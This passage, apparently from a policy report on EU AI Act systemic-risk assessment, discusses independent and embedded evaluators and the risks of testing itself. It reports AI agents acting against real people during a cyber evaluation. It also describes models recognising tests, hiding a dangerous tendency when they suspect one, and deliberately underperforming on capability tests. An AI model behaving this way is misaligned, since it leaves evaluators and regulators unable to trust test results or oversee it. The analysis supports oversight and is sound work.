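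| Each warning sign leads to an action by a named post | The provider promises only to "monitor the situation" |

Counting how many checks an assessment passes would be a mistake, because some failures matter far more than others. If the inputs are missing, for example, the reviewer can't check the calculation or see how different inputs would change the result. A reviewer with only a day should recalculate the main result, find the input value that would reverse the decision, and read the record of past forecasts. Even an assessment that passes every check can miss a path to harm that nobody thought of.

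### Independent and embedded evaluators

Under the Code, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. Independent tests are not required if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one, or if the signatory searched early and found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and proper information security.

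The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence, and presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. This standard is hard to meet because the field is small and providers often pay for the tests or supply the computing power. When the Commission appoints experts itself, it must consider any ownership, staff or resources they share with a provider, and any contracts they have had with one over at least the previous 12 months. A contract counts against an expert but does not automatically exclude them.

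These rules cover tests of the model. The Code does not similarly require an outsider to review the tier timeline, the risk model or the panel study, although these involve most of the judgement in a long-term assessment. A provider should pay for such a review anyway, and it would need different people from those who test the model, because someone who is excellent at finding ways around a model's safeguards may know little about labour economics or survey design.

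Embedded evaluation could cover more of the assessment. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes it as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office will hold an online workshop on the subject in January 2027. It has asked for proposals on how evaluators should qualify, what they should see, how long they should stay, and when a provider may redact or delay their reports. Access might include incident records, logs of internal use and advance notice of new training methods.

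Unlike someone who tests one model for two weeks, an evaluator who stays for a year can see a forecast when the provider makes it, watch how managers respond, and compare the forecast with the next model's results. But people who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share their assumptions. The AI Office suggests cooling-off periods and rotation of individual evaluators as possible safeguards. Rotation makes a five-year assessment harder, because new evaluators were not there when the provider made its promises in the first year. The evaluating organisation should keep its own dated record of forecasts and promises as its staff change.

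Anthropic's redactions to METR's October 2026 assessment suggest that publication rights will probably be the most difficult subject. A redacted report can still be useful if the evaluator is allowed to say what is missing and whether it affects the conclusion. The AI Office includes this option among its questions. The AI Office should also receive the full version, since it is already required to protect business secrets.

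Testing can be dangerous. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents took action against real people during an evaluation. It resumed most of its work around the end of September, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. A provider whose plan depends on an outside test in a particular month should allow for interruptions like this.

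### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Good behaviour in that test is therefore weaker evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary use, although the result does not show that the model changed its behaviour because it suspected a test.

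Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and a test would reveal the tendency 80 per cent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it has the tendency falls to about 2 per cent. Now suppose that a model with the tendency recognises the test 96 per cent of the time and hides the tendency whenever it does so. The test then reveals the tendency only about 3 per cent of the time, and the evaluator learns almost nothing from a pass, which lowers the chance from 10 to 9.7 per cent. This is the worst case, because a real model might recognise a test without hiding anything.

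Evaluators can reduce the problem by comparing test results with records of real use, or by examining a model's internal activity as well as its answers. Both require more access than an ordinary customer has. Commenting on the Commission's draft procedural rules, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argued that the depth of access affects how rigorous an evaluation is and how much confidence others can place in it.

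A model's ability to tell when it is being tested is most serious for assessments of loss of control, where the assessor wants to know what the model would do when nobody is watching. The model could also deliberately do badly on capability tests, which would make it appear to reach a capability tier later than it did. Test recognition matters much less for slow harms. For example, assessors can check whether caseworkers are losing skills by testing them without AI, and the model plays no part in that test.

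### Who should assess risks to society as a whole

There are strong reasons for providers to do this work. They know what people ask their models, when the next training run will finish and which safeguards they could add. They can also act on a finding immediately, for instance by changing how an assistant answers schoolchildren. Article 55 places the duty on them, and it seems fair for a company that profits from a model to pay to study its harms. If a public body did all the assessment, a provider could more easily treat systemic risk as someone else's responsibility.

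But each provider sees only its own part of the market and has a product to sell. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power, test results and similar matters. The conflict of interest is worse for distant harms than for sudden ones. A manager who approves a release in 2027 may benefit from it the same year, and will probably have left long before anyone can show that the five-year estimate was too low.

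A public body could add up model use across all providers and compare it with school results, hospital records or the number of local newspapers. It could also continue a study after a provider retires a model or goes bankrupt. Some of the decisions are also political. Elected representatives, not a company's risk officer, should decide how much damage to local news is acceptable in return for better access to information.

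Public bodies have weaknesses besides a shortage of staff. They depend on providers for much of the data, and they can be slow. They can also have a stake in the result, even though they sell nothing. The Commission promotes the use of AI in Europe as well as regulating it, so it might not welcome a finding that widespread adoption is harmful. An assessment by a public body would therefore need outside review too, perhaps by the scientific panel.

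Dividing the work between a public body and the providers seems better than giving it all to either, and the EU-wide bank stress tests could be a model. In those tests, a public body designs a common adverse scenario, the banks calculate their own losses under it, and supervisors challenge the results. For AI, a public body could publish a few scenarios for adoption and the labour market, and run the shared survey panel. Each provider would estimate what its own models contribute in each scenario and what it could change. The AI Office could then compare the estimates. If the panel found that 90 per cent of voters used an assistant for political information, but the providers' figures added up to only 60 per cent, at least one provider would have undercounted.

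When the work is divided, the main danger is that each side assumes the other is assessing a particular harm. The public body should publish a list of who is assessing what, and providers should treat any harm missing from it as their own responsibility. Providers can't wait for the list, because the duty under Article 55 already applies.
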